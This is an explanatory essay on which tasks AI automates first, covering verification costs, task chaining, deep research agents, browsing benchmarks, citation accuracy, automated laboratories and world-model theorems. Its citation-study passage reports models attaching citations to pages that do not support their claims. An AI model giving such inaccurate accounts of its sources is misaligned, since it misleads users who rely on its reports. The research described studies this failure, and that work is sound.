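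Some tasks also depend on knowledge that nobody has written down, such as which supplier always delivers late or that the finance director dislikes pie charts. Karpathy expects tasks that combine real-world knowledge, context and common sense to be automated later. Mertens and colleagues put all the relevant information into the prompt, so the models didn't have to find it. They acknowledge that collecting it in a real workplace may be difficult or expensive, or that regulations may prevent it. Their success rates therefore describe what AI can do once someone has given it the information it needs.

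These causes often occur together, which makes them difficult to separate. Programming has good automatic scorers, a huge public record of code, no physical component and relatively good documentation. It is also the work that AI developers understand best and most want to speed up. Its early place in the order is consistent with verifier's law, but also with several other explanations.

### When handing a task over pays

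People may not hand over a task that AI already does fairly well, partly because they may have no known answer to check its work against. A developer who trains a model on old maths problems has the answers, but a user with a new problem has to check the result some other way.

An illustration with invented numbers shows how much checking matters. A person needs 60 minutes to do a task and 10 minutes to check an AI's attempt. The person catches every failure and redoes the task by hand. If the AI succeeds with probability *q*, the expected time is

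10 + (1 − *q*) × 60 minutes.

Handing a task to AI saves time on average when the AI's success rate, *q*, exceeds the time needed to check the result divided by the time needed to do the task by hand. For a 60-minute task, the threshold is 10/60, or about 17%, if checking takes 10 minutes, and 45/60, or 75%, if checking takes 45 minutes.

| AI's success rate | Expected minutes if checking takes 10 | Expected minutes if checking takes 45 |
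|---|---|---|
| 20% | 58 | 93 |
| 50% | 40 | 75 |
| 75% | 25 | 60 |
| 90% | 16 | 51 |

Whether an AI is worth using for a task depends on how long its work takes to check, as well as how often it succeeds. A 20% success rate is just enough when checking is quick, but 70% is too low when checking is slow.

The 17% threshold is based on the assumption that the person catches every failure. Suppose instead that the 10-minute check misses one failure in ten, and each missed failure takes 20 hours to fix later. A failed attempt then takes an average of 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 1,200 = 174 minutes to put right, on top of the check, and the threshold rises to about 71%. A small chance of a mistake that takes many hours to fix can therefore delay handover as much as slow checking does. The illustration also ignores the time needed to explain the task, the price of running the AI, legal barriers, and customers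 who want to deal with a person.

In Mertens and colleagues' study, AI's average success rate ranged only from 49.8% in legal work to 69% in installation, maintenance and repair. They didn't measure how long it takes to check AI's work, but that probably varies far more. A caterer can glance at a suggested menu, while a lawyer may have to look up every case that a memo cites. If checking time does vary that much, it may affect which written tasks people hand over first more than AI's ability does.

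### Steps automated together

The calculation so far treats each task separately, but most work comes in sequences. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model this with the example of a data scientist who defines a business question, fetches the data, builds an analysis, drafts a report and presents the findings. If AI does the three middle steps in one go, the data scientist checks only the draft report. Demirer and colleagues call such a block of steps a chain. (They reserve the word "automated" for the steps inside it that nobody reviews, and call the reviewed step "augmented". Both are automation in the broader sense used here.)

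The expected human time for a chain is

*t* / (*q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ)

where *t* is the time needed to request and check the last step once, and each *q* is the probability that AI gets one of the steps right. The person repeats the attempt until the whole chain succeeds. For a single step, this gives the same threshold as the calculation above, with *t* as the checking time.

Suppose each step takes 10 minutes by hand, or 8 minutes to request from AI and check. AI is then worth using on a single step only if it succeeds more than 80% of the time. Suppose it succeeds 95% of the time at fetching the data, 75% at the analysis and 95% at the report. If the data scientist does the analysis by hand and uses AI for the other two steps, the total is 8/0.95 + 10 + 8/0.95, or about 26.8 minutes. If AI does all three steps as a chain, with one request and check, the total is 8/(0.95 × 0.75 × 0.95),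 or about 11.8 minutes. The chain takes less than half the time, even though AI isn't good enough at the analysis to be worth using on that step alone.

The same firm might have another step that AI gets right 78% of the time, between two steps that only people can do. Automating that step alone would take 8/0.78, or about 10.3 minutes, so a person keeps doing it. The firm has automated a step where AI is 75% reliable before one where it is 78% reliable, because of the steps around them.

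The model's weak point is its assumption that checking a chain takes no longer than checking its last step. If the AI fetched the wrong year's data, the report may still look fine, and the reviewer may have to trace the figures back to their source to find the error. In the example above, the chain no longer saves time once the final check takes more than about 18 minutes. The model also assumes that failures are independent and that the reviewer recognises every one.

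If the model is roughly right, the order of a job's steps matters as well as what they are. Suppose a job has ten steps, each taking 5 minutes by hand or 1 minute to request from AI and check. AI always succeeds at five of them and succeeds only a tenth of the time at the rest. If easy and hard steps alternate, the fastest way to divide the work between the person and AI takes 30 minutes. If the five easy steps come first, AI can do them as a single chain, with one request and one check, and the job takes 26 minutes. Demirer and colleagues compare lecturing with tutoring. A lecturer can do the research, slides and examples together before class, whereas a tutor does similar things in between exchanges with a student. In *How AI is reshaping workflows and redefining jobs*, Burnham quotes Peyman Shahidi, who helped develop the model, warning that a single step that is "super hard" for AI can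 undermine the whole operation.

Chaining can also make automation arrive suddenly even when AI improves smoothly. One of the paper's examples has a short step that needs a skilled worker and a long one that needs little skill. AI quality, *α*, is the chance that AI succeeds at a step of standard difficulty. When *α* is below 0.25, people do both steps, at a cost of 18 units. As *α* rises from 0.25 to about 0.77, AI assists only with the easier step, and the cost falls slowly to about 12.5. Above that, it is cheaper to have AI do both steps in a chain and employ one less skilled worker to check the result, and the cost falls steeply towards 2. At that switch, AI gets the harder step right only about one time in five. The firm saves by no longer employing the skilled worker, but this depends on the less skilled worker noticing failures in work they couldn't do themselves, which seems a lot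 to ask.

Demirer and colleagues tested the model by combining O\*NET tasks with Anthropic's data on what people do with Claude. They found that the steps people give to AI tend to be next to one another, and that occupations use AI less when the steps suited to it are scattered. Neighbouring steps might simply be alike, for example because both involve writing, so the researchers also compared similar steps in different occupations. They found that AI was more likely to do a step where it also did the neighbouring ones. This is useful evidence, but the order of steps in each occupation was generated by a GPT model rather than observed in real work.

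Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude, provides looser support. The interviewees said that the most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around it, as the chaining model would predict. However, the companies were all Anthropic's customers and probably keener on AI than most.

### The measurability gap

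Catalini and colleagues expect verifying results to become a bigger obstacle as AI improves. Computing power and accumulated knowledge keep reducing the cost of automating a task, but the cost of verifying the result depends on human time. They call the difference between what agents can do and what people can afford to verify the "measurability gap". They think chat, images and short pieces of code were the first widely used AI products because people can check them in seconds.

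They sort work into four zones by whether it is cheap to automate and whether it is affordable to verify. A short program with good tests is both, so it belongs to the "safe industrial zone". Repairing a leaking pipe would fit the "human artisan zone", since it is hard to automate but anyone can see whether the leak has stopped. Work in the "pure tacit zone" can be neither automated nor verified. The "runaway risk zone" is the troubling one, because AI does the work cheaply and people can't afford to check it.

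A careful employer using the threshold above would keep people on tasks in the runaway risk zone. Catalini and colleagues predict that many firms will give those tasks to AI anyway and skip the checking, because the firm keeps the savings while much of the damage falls on others. If they're right, tasks that are slow to check may be automated quite early when others bear the harm from mistakes. Their argument is a theoretical model, and the cost of checking is less fixed than it implies, since people can write tests and answer keys in advance. AI can also do some of the checking, though Catalini and colleagues warn that an AI checker may have the same blind spots as the system it checks.

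Some evidence from Anthropic suggests that human attention is running short. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, agents working interactively with employees logged six hours for every hour the employees worked. Reading everything their agents produced would take even non-technical staff half the working week. Business Today's article on the study, *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, reports that the agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for human input. The share of interactive sessions devoted to setting up and supervising AI rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026.

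Anthropic sells these agents and uses them far more than most companies do, so the figures may show how other firms will use agents or may only reflect an unusual workplace. The waiting time is also ambiguous, because an idle agent costs little and some employees may have left a session open while they were away.

### Predicting the order

Long before there was much AI use to observe, researchers tried to predict which work AI would automate. Epoch AI's review, whose newest sources date from 2023, sorts their methods into three groups. Some researchers rate the features of tasks, usually with the help of AI experts. Others match task descriptions to the wording of AI patents. A third group asks experts to estimate when AI will automate tasks.

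The results depended heavily on the method. In 2013 Frey and Osborne asked AI researchers which of 70 occupations machines could fully automate, extended the answers to other occupations, and put about half of US employment at high risk. In 2016 Arntz and colleagues looked instead at the tasks within occupations and put the high-risk share at 9% across the OECD countries. Epoch AI compared several AI-specific measures occupation by occupation. The two that agreed best had a correlation of about 0.28, meaning that one explained 8% of the variation in the other. The remaining AI measures had no correlation with one another.

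The measures may capture different things, but no single ranking of "jobs most at risk" is settled. Epoch AI found several faults in the methods that help explain why their results disagree. Most methods assessed only whether AI could do a task in principle, leaving out costs, incentives and the reorganisation of work. Many did not clearly distinguish doing a whole task from helping with part of it. Only the surveys gave dates, and their respondents disagreed widely. Most of these researchers were estimating when AI would be able to do the work, while many readers wanted to know when employers would hand it over to AI.

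Eloundou and colleagues avoided some of the vagueness in 2023 by asking whether a system like ChatGPT could at least halve the time a task takes. Their ratings matched early case studies in customer support, translation, programming and consulting. Epoch AI found this unsurprising, because Eloundou and colleagues had designed the ratings when such systems were already available.

### What people hand over now

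Anthropic's usage records show directly which tasks people have handed over to its products. Programming is still the most common use. Anthropic reported in January 2026 that the ten most common tasks, out of more than 3,000, accounted for 24% of conversations on its Claude.ai website, and most of those ten were related to coding.

The trend towards delegation has been uneven. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that the share of conversations in which users delegated a complete task had risen from 27% to 39%. But by January 2026, conversations in which people learned, asked for feedback or worked through several versions had grown to just over half of those on Claude's website. Businesses that connect their own software to Claude still mostly used it to automate tasks, presumably because when a program sends thousands of documents to a model, nobody is there to discuss each one.

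Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) classified what Claude produced in each conversation in its chat product and in Cowork, an agent product for general work. The most common outputs were explanations (17%), documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%), while code and technical work made up about a sixth. Explanations and guidance mostly help a person who goes on to do something else, so a large part of this use is augmentation.

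The researchers also rated how much Claude decided for itself, on a scale from 1 to 5. Calculations, translations and answers to questions scored lowest, and apps, websites, games and presentations scored highest. These ratings don't measure automation. Claude may do an entire translation and still score low, because the original text leaves it little to decide. But the high scores fit the argument about checking, since a website involves hundreds of small decisions and its owner can see whether the result works.

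People also did more work themselves on tasks from better-paid occupations, rather than leaving the AI to do them alone. Conversations about tasks from the highest-paid third of occupations had 1.53 times as many turns as those about tasks from the lowest-paid third, and Claude wrote 1.34 times as much in each turn.

The product people used also mattered. On average, Claude had 0.37 points more autonomy in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork, and about two thirds of the gap came from people delegating more of the same tasks. When people produced a blog post or article, the median chat or Cowork conversation took 13 rounds, while the median Claude Code session took a single prompt. A gap of 0.26 points in autonomy remained when the researchers compared only conversations that used Sonnet, one of Anthropic's models. The model's ability can't explain the difference in rounds, but the product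 may not account for all of it, because people who choose a coding agent to write a blog post are probably more comfortable delegating to begin with.

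## Gathering data

Most of the evidence so far comes from work where the AI already had the information it needed. Mertens and colleagues, for instance, put all of it into the prompt. In a real workplace, someone has to gather that information first, which can be a large part of the job.

Gathering data covers four activities: retrieving what people have already recorded, asking people for information, measuring the physical world, and deciding what to collect next. Someone choosing electric bicycles for a delivery firm might read published reviews, ask the couriers what goes wrong with their current bikes, time how long a battery lasts on the local hills, and use the results to decide which model to try next.

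### How a deep research system works

Looking up a fact whose source is known, such as yesterday's exchange rate, takes one query and no agent. Retrieval becomes an agentic task when nobody knows which page has the answer. OpenAI, Google and Perplexity sell "deep research" systems for such questions. These systems search the web on their own and write a report with citations.

Allabadi, Bradbury and Malof (2025), in *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents*, describe an open-source system, ODR+, in enough detail to follow. One question they discuss is about a short-lived television series of the 1990s. Its cast included an actor born in Tennessee, another who was a Caribbean immigrant, and a third whose father had spent over thirty years in law enforcement. ODR+ handles such a question as follows:

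1. A language model extracts the constraints: the decade, the short run and the facts about the three actors.
2. The model turns them into smaller questions, for example which actors in 1990s series came from Tennessee.
3. The program sends one of these to a search engine. It repeats the same search several times, because the rankings vary, and keeps the pages that come up most often.
4. The model extracts the relevant passages from each page, and the program stores them with the page's address.
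5. The model reviews everything collected so far. It proposes an answer if it can, rates its own confidence and suggests further questions. If one page names a likely series, the next search might be about the rest of its cast.
6. The program repeats steps 3 to 5 until the model is confident enough or the time runs out.
7. The model writes up the answer with its justification. A commercial system would write a longer report here, with links beside its claims.

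Step 5 makes the task agentic because earlier results shape the later searches. The system that Allabadi and colleagues started from had no such step. It made one search, opened the top result and answered from that page, and it got none of 60 test questions right. ODR+ got six right (10%). Systems from Anthropic and Google also scored zero, so this is thin evidence that the step helps, though it is what one would expect.

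### Browsing benchmarks

The 60 questions came from BrowseComp, a benchmark of 1,266 questions that OpenAI published in 2025. Its first author was Jason Wei, who also proposed verifier's law. The question-writers started from an answer, such as a television series, and listed facts that together fit only that answer. This makes the answer hard to find but easy to confirm. They also made sure that another person couldn't find the answer within ten minutes and that the AI systems of the time failed to find it.

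People find these questions very hard. For *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), which introduces a successor to BrowseComp, researchers screened professional annotators on ten of the original benchmark's questions. Annotators had to work for at least two hours before giving up, and needed only two right answers to pass. Allabadi and colleagues report that most AI systems scored below 10% when BrowseComp launched, and that the best reached about 50% with a great deal of computing. In September 2026, OpenAI reported 91.5% for its flagship model in *GPT-6 Astra*. The Steel.dev leaderboard, which mostly lists companies' own figures, records 93.3% for a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 that uses several agents at once.

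These scores overstate how well the systems search, because models remember many of the answers. *LiveBrowseComp* reports that one model, MiniMax M2.5, answered 44.5% of BrowseComp questions in at least one of four attempts without a search tool. The researchers then gave it a collection of documents from which they had removed everything that supported the right answers, and searching that collection lowered its score to 8%. This was a harsh test, because the collection still contained documents chosen to be misleading. More than half of the models' queries started from their own guesses rather than from something they had just read.

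The new benchmark has 335 questions that depend on facts less than 90 days old. Every model answered fewer than 2% of them from memory, and with search, the models scored 25 to 40 percentage points lower than they did on BrowseComp. People found the two benchmarks about equally hard.

Other successors change the language or the type of evidence. *K-BrowseComp* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) contains questions about Korea. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 45.7% on the 300 that people wrote and checked, compared with a reported 84.4% on the original benchmark. Part of the drop may come from a limit of ten searches per question, although doubling the limit made little difference to two weaker models' scores.

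Lee and colleagues also gave native Korean speakers 60 questions, half of them machine-written, with 30 minutes for each. The people solved 9 and GPT-5.5 solved 26. The people left 44 questions unanswered, while the model left only 10. The people were right on 9 of the 16 questions they answered and the model on 26 of 50, nearly the same rate. The model solved more because it reached an answer more often, but it was no better at telling a right answer from a wrong one.

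The advantage disappears when the evidence isn't mostly text. *HyperBrowseComp* (Aji, Ramadhan and colleagues, 2026) contains 423 questions in 13 languages, and about 64% of them need something like a video, a map or a scanned book. One German question requires finding a moment in a video about a driving game, working out which real street it shows, identifying the bank there and reading its 2010 remuneration report. The best of five models, Gemini 3.7 Flash, scored 31.7%. On a sample of 30 questions, people got 15 right and the model got 13, and only 8 questions were in both groups. Aji and colleagues didn't test GPT-6 Astra, so the best current score may be higher.

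### Finding a source and judging it

A report can cite a real and relevant page that doesn't support the claim next to it. In *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), Onweller, Lumer and colleagues at the accounting firm PwC measured how often this happens. They had 14 models write cited reports in answer to research questions. A program then extracted each claim with its citation and fetched the cited page, and another language model judged whether the page supported the claim.

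For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and more than 80% of the pages were on the right topic. The pages supported a much smaller share of the claims, from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. More searching lowered this share. As the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, while the shares of working links and relevant pages hardly changed.

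The exact percentages are uncertain. The judge counted a claim as unsupported if the page didn't mention it or was unclear about it, so many of these claims may still be true. The program also applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, including some it may not have been intended to cover. Other methods give different figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites one benchmark on which citation accuracy ranged from 78% to 94%, and another on which the best system scored only 65% for citation quality.

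The pattern is better supported than any single percentage. Lee and colleagues found that many failures came after the model had retrieved relevant evidence. For example, it might settle on a plausible candidate too early or lose track of one of the conditions in the question. In *LiveBrowseComp*, the models whose searches the researchers traced used the supporting evidence they had retrieved less than a third of the time. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) traced citation errors through systems in which several agents pass information along. In systems with stronger models, the main fault was wrong citations by the agent that coordinated the others.

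The need to check citations limits how much of the work people can hand over. At two minutes per citation, a report with 60 citations takes two hours to check. That's much less time than the report might take to write, but far more than most readers will spend on it.

### Eliciting information from people

A fixed questionnaire isn't agentic, because its author settles every question before anybody answers. Web forms have long administered such questionnaires without an interviewer. In an interview, though, the next question can depend on the last answer. If a courier says the bikes fail in wet weather, a good interviewer drops the next planned question and asks which part fails.

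Language models can ask follow-up questions too. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra fills in routine gaps from context and asks focused questions when the answer could change the outcome. In Codex, it can continue work that doesn't depend on the reply, and it waits for the user before consequential decisions. This is a company's account of its own product, and it covers an easy case because the person answering wants the task done. Interviewers often have to question people who are busy, wary or mistaken.

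Elicitation is also hard to train. A first interview with someone can't be repeated, and there is no answer key showing what a better question would have brought out. A developer could train a model on simulated people, but a simulated courier can reveal only what is in the simulation, while interviewers question real couriers to learn things nobody has written down. If verifiability matters as much as Wei and Karpathy think, AI should take over skilled interviewing later than web search, though this prediction rests on theory and could be wrong.

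### Measuring the physical world

Instruments have long taken routine readings unattended. Like a thermostat, a weather station that records the temperature every minute repeats a fixed task and needs no agent. Experiments are harder to automate because the set-up changes each time and somebody has to interpret the result.

Self-driving laboratories automate some of this work. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes their basic cycle. The system represents what is known so far, selects the next experiment, translates it into machine instructions and runs it. The results inform the next choice. Mistakes matter more here than in a written report because a wrong command can damage equipment, waste scarce materials or endanger people.

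The best-known example is A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in the United States, which makes inorganic compounds. It combines predictions from computer calculations, recipes learned from the scientific literature, and robots that carry out the synthesis. According to Chemistry World, its team reported that A-Lab ran independently for 17 days, doing 21 experiments a day, or roughly 350 in all, and made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted.

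Other scientists disputed whether the materials were new and whether the evidence showed that A-Lab had made them. A published critique concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials. Much of the argument was about X-ray diffraction, which identifies a crystal from how it scatters X-rays. A-Lab's software had interpreted the diffraction patterns. VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science* reported that Gerbrand Ceder, one of the project's leaders, defended the results but conceded that a human could do a higher-quality analysis.

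Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues later explained in *Author Correction* that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake. After re-analysing the patterns by hand, they confirmed 36 of the 40 reported successes and found the other four inconclusive.

So the robots did make most of what the team said they had made, which is impressive for 17 days. The weak points were reading the measurements and judging their significance. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) similarly concludes that contact with the physical world doesn't remove the risk of misinterpretation and makes independent replication more necessary.

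Automated laboratories have since spread, but people remain involved. *The convergent laboratory* (2026) describes seven that Sargent and colleagues built for work ranging from medicinal chemistry to polymers. Scientists could inspect and directly edit what the learning system had inferred, and the paper describes this use of human expertise, more than the automation alone, as the key innovation.

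### Deciding what to collect next

A standard example shows what a system gains by choosing each query based on earlier answers. Suppose a company has 1,000 nightly versions of its code, in order. A fault entered at some point and has been in every version since. The company wants to find the first faulty version, and testing a version shows only whether it has the fault.

A system that chooses each test using the earlier results starts with version 500. If that one works, the fault came later and the system tests version 750. If it fails, the system tests version 250. Each test halves the remaining possibilities. Ten tests are always enough, because they can distinguish 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possibilities and there are only 1,001 at the start, counting the possibility that no version is faulty.

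A system that must choose all its tests in advance has to test all 1,000 versions to be certain where the fault began. If it skips version 400, for example, it can't determine whether the fault began in version 400 or 401, because every other version gives the same result in both cases.

A compromise is to test in two rounds. The system first tests 31 evenly spaced versions, which leaves gaps of at most 31 versions. The results show which gap contains the change, and the system then tests every version in that gap.

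| Rounds of testing | Most tests needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 62 |
| 10 | 10 |

Looking at the results once removes about 94% of the tests. Choosing every test separately adds a smaller saving and can be slower. If each test takes a night and the shop has 1,000 computers, the fixed list finishes in one night and halving takes ten. Halving is also fragile, because one wrong result sends the search into the wrong half.

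The same principle applies in statistics. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* notes that a trial can often stop after a fraction of the usual sample if its organisers examine results as they arrive. It goes on to argue that choosing its own data makes a system more intelligent. Self-driving laboratories commonly use Bayesian optimisation, in which a statistical model predicts the result of each untried experiment and how uncertain that prediction is. The program then chooses an experiment by considering both, favouring good predicted results and high uncertainty. If a compound has formed best at around 800°C so far, the next trial might be at 830°C, or at 1,100°C if nobody has tried a temperature close to that.

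Gathering data well is therefore partly agentic, even when the final product is only information. But choosing each step based on earlier results doesn't always require an agent in the full sense. A few lines of code can carry out the halving method, and Bayesian optimisation follows a formula once somebody has specified the possible experiments and what counts as a good result. A deep research system has to generate its next question itself, because it has no such list to choose from.

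### A verdict on each activity

AI has automated retrieval furthest, at least for text. Hard searches are agentic tasks, and current systems often complete them when most people would give up. AI is less reliable at judging whether a source supports a claim, so a careful user still has to check the citations.

Questionnaires were automated early and don't need an agent, but a good interview does need one and will probably be automated late. The evidence on elicitation is the weakest of the four ways of gathering data.

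In physical measurement, AI automates routine readings early and experiments late, because experiments are agentic. Specially built laboratories can run experiments for weeks, but their results still need expert review.

Deciding what data to collect next always depends on earlier results. Simple programs already do this well when people have fixed the options and the measure of success. Choosing a question worth investigating is much more open-ended, and people still did most of that in the laboratories described here.

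## Building world models

A delivery firm might time how long an electric bicycle's battery runs on the local hills to predict whether the bicycle will last a whole shift. A lot of data is useful mainly because it improves predictions like this. A world model is whatever lets a system make such predictions by estimating what will happen next, given the present situation and an action.

Researchers use the term "world model" loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) lists learned simulators, video generators, models of a system's dynamics, and models that output predictions and actions together as examples. It adds that even a system trained only to choose actions may contain an implicit world model.

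### What people call a world model

Some world models are simulators, which imitate the world for a person or another program to use. WebWorld, one of Zhu's recent examples, predicts the consequences of an agent's actions on the web, so the agent can try out a step before taking it. Video predictors also simulate the world, by generating the next frames from the frames so far. DreamZero, a recent model for robots, generates future observations and the robot's actions together.

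Other world models predict one step at a time, and a planning program calls them repeatedly. LeWorldModel is a recent example. Instead of generating pictures, it compresses each observation into a list of numbers and predicts how an action will change the list. A program can plan with such a predictor as follows:

1. It compresses the current observation, and an observation of the goal, into two lists.
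2. It proposes a number of possible action sequences.
3. It runs the predictor step by step to estimate where each sequence would lead.
4. It selects the sequence whose predicted end is closest to the goal.
5. It carries out only the first action, takes a new observation and starts again.

Starting again after every action stops small prediction errors from building up unnoticed. The model could also compress every observation into the same list, which would make its predictions perfectly accurate but useless. To avoid this, LeWorldModel is trained to keep the lists spread out in a bell-shaped distribution.

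A network can also pick up predictive knowledge while training for something else. Language models get some from the text they train on, and researchers have recently used GPT-6 Astra and Claude to control robots. There is older evidence from Othello-GPT, a network trained only on the moves of Othello games, which developed an internal representation of the board. (Representing the board isn't the same as predicting how a move will change it, so this is only part of a world model in the sense used here.)

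It can be hard to tell from outside whether a system has a world model. Fast-WAM learned to predict both video and actions, but it can produce actions without generating future frames. Zhu reports that it performs competitively with systems that generate both video and actions. Most of the benefit of predicting video may come from training.

### Can an agent do without one?

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model. On this view, a robot that keeps looking at its surroundings and reacting to them doesn't need to predict them. Many developers have since built "model-free" systems, which learn what to do without a separate component for prediction.

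*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) traces the opposite view to Conant and Ashby's "good regulator" theorem of 1970, according to which every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. The theorem proves less than its slogan suggests. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that a regulator can satisfy it by responding to every situation in the same way, and such a regulator doesn't need to predict anything.

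Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind set out to prove something stronger. They consider an environment with a finite number of states, where the agent always observes its current state and can eventually get from any state to any other. In each state, the agent has at least two actions, and each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. They define a world model as a set of estimates of all these probabilities with a limit on the error.

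The agent receives goals made of sub-goals. In one example, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a series of actions, each with the right outcome, or find an engineer and raise the alarm. Goal depth, *n*, is the number of sub-goals that the agent must achieve in order. An eight-step repair has a depth of 8. When a goal offers alternatives, as the robot's does, its depth is that of the longest alternative.

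The failure rate, *d*, is relative to the best possible agent, not to perfect success. Suppose the best possible robot would manage the repair or the alarm 80% of the time. A robot with a failure rate of 0.1 must succeed at least 0.9 × 80% = 72% of the time. It must reach at least 90% of the best possible success rate on every goal up to depth *n*.

### The main theorem

Theorem 1 concerns any agent that meets this standard for some *n* greater than 1. From the agent's choices alone, one can recover each probability *P* with an error of at most

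√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *d*)) )

For an outcome that happens half the time, so that *P* = 0.5, the formula gives these limits:

| Failure rate *d* | Goal depth *n* | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 | 0.24 |
| 0.1 | 101 | 0.07 |
| 0.9 | 101 | 0.22 |
| 0.9 | 1,001 | 0.07 |

At a depth of 11, the agent might treat a 50% chance as anything from 26% to 74%, a range too wide to count as much knowledge. At a depth of 101, the range narrows to about 43% to 57%. More surprisingly, the last row shows that an agent that does only a tenth as well as the best possible agent must still contain estimates this accurate, provided it keeps up that standard on goals with 1,001 steps.

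For rare events, however, the limit on the error can be larger than the probability itself. When *P* is 0.01, *d* is 0.1 and *n* is 101, the limit is about 0.015, so an agent could treat a one-in-a-hundred accident as impossible and still meet the standard.

### How choices reveal probabilities

The proof works by giving the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and seeing which one it pursues. Suppose a lift door opens 70% of the time when a robot presses the call button. A researcher tells the robot either to light a green lamp and then have the door open at most *k* times in ten attempts, or to light a red lamp and then have it open more than *k* times. The robot has to light a lamp before its first attempt, which commits it to one of the two outcomes.

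| *k* | Chance of at most *k* openings | Chance of more than *k* | Better lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Red |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Red |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Green |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Green |

The researcher repeats the question with *k* at 0, 1, 2 and so on. The best possible robot switches from red to green when *k* reaches 7, and dividing 7 by the ten attempts gives an estimate of 0.7. The researcher never sees whether the door opens, so the information must come from whatever determines the robot's choice of lamp.

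If the robot is imperfect, the value of *k* at which it switches lamps is less certain. With a failure rate of 0.5, it may choose the worse lamp whenever that lamp is at least half as likely as the better one to lead to success. It could then pick either lamp when *k* is 6 or 7, so the researcher's estimate could be 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8. More attempts narrow this range, because the share of openings in a thousand attempts will rarely be far from 70%. They also make the goal deeper, which is why accuracy improves with depth. Each attempt adds two sub-goals (getting back to the lift and pressing the button, then getting the specified result) and the lamp adds one, so ten attempts make a goal of depth 21.

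### Agents with only immediate goals

However, Richens and colleagues prove in Theorem 2 that if an agent pursues only the immediate result of its first action, its choices can't be used to narrow down any of the individual probabilities, even if the agent is optimal.

An agent choosing a single action only needs to rank its options, and very different probabilities can produce the same ranking. If pressing the button opens a lift door more often than knocking on the door does, a robot that always presses the button is making the right choice, whether the chances are 90% and 80% or 2% and 1%. The actual probabilities matter when the robot has to decide whether a plan that involves ten lift rides is worth attempting.

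A system could do some single-step work very well without an accurate world model. A spam filter, for example, has to put each message in the right folder, but it doesn't need to predict what the recipient will do next.

### The experiment

Richens and colleagues also tested whether they could extract a world model in practice. They generated a random environment with 20 states and five actions, each with at most five possible outcomes. They trained agents on records of random wandering through it, from 500 to 10,000 steps long, with ten agents for each length. They then estimated the probabilities of the outcomes from the agents' choices, using a simpler version of the method in the proof.

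The average error fell with the agents' experience and with the depth of the goals. For agents trained on 500 steps, raising the maximum goal depth from 10 to 600 reduced the error from 0.171 to 0.155. For agents trained on 10,000 steps, the same change reduced it from 0.066 to 0.031. Deeper goals helped very little with the inexperienced agents, presumably because the agents' own estimates were poor and deeper goals couldn't improve them.

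Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the standard in Theorem 1. The method still recovered fairly accurate probabilities when an agent did well on average, which suggests that the theorem's requirement of competence at *every* goal is stricter than necessary.

But these agents were model-based, meaning that each learned an explicit model from its experience and planned with it. The extraction method had access only to the agents' choices, so the experiment is good evidence that a hidden model can be recovered from behaviour. It provides no evidence that a model-free agent would form one, and only the theorem supports that claim.

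### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem assumes a much tidier environment than the ones where agents work. Its probabilities never change, as they can when a company redesigns its website. Its agent sees everything relevant, whereas a coding agent can't see an unrecorded setting on a customer's server. The theorem's agent can also return to any earlier state, so it can't make an irreversible mistake like deleting the only copy of a file.

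The proof also uses unusual goals that nobody gives a delivery robot, such as making a lift door open at most seven times in ten attempts. It requires competence at only about as many of these either-or goals as there are attempts, but a robot that has only ever carried parcels may lack that competence. The theorem then doesn't apply to that robot, even if it carries parcels very well.

An agent can also contain information without using it. Theorem 1 is about the agent's policy, the rule that turns its goal and its observations so far into an action. That policy could be an enormous table that lists the best action for every goal and every history. A researcher could use the lamp method to extract accurate probabilities from the table, even though nothing in it makes a prediction and no part of the system consults a model. Richens and colleagues prove that the information exists, but they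 make no claim about whether the agent plans with it.

Brooks's position therefore still holds in part. A developer may still build a capable agent without designing a predictive component. But under the theorem's assumptions, no agent can handle a wide range of long goals without the information that such a component would hold.

### Relaxing the assumptions

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, February 2026) has since loosened two of the restrictions. It allows agents that choose partly at random. The failure rate must then be below 0.5, because a robot that tossed a coin to pick its lamp would do at least half as well as the best robot, yet its choices would reveal nothing about the lift. The estimates are also less accurate. For *P* = 0.5, a failure rate of 0.1 and a depth of 101, the limit on the error rises from 0.07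 to about 0.12.

Cifuentes also proves the result for agents that can't fully observe their environment, though this is more surprising than useful. Even a robot with no working sensors could meet the standard. Because the goals have no deadline, it could wander at random until it had pressed the lift button ten times. Its only informed decision would be which lamp to light. The robot could succeed this way because the goals refer to what actually happens, whether or not it can tell. If they referred to what the robot observes, which is closer to how people judge most work, the result would not hold.

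His most useful change may be to simplify the goals. He shows that goals with two simple alternatives are enough, such as "the door opens on the next attempt" or "the door stays shut three times running". These are less contrived than a count of openings in ten attempts, and an agent needs to be competent at far fewer of them. The environment must still be finite and unchanging.

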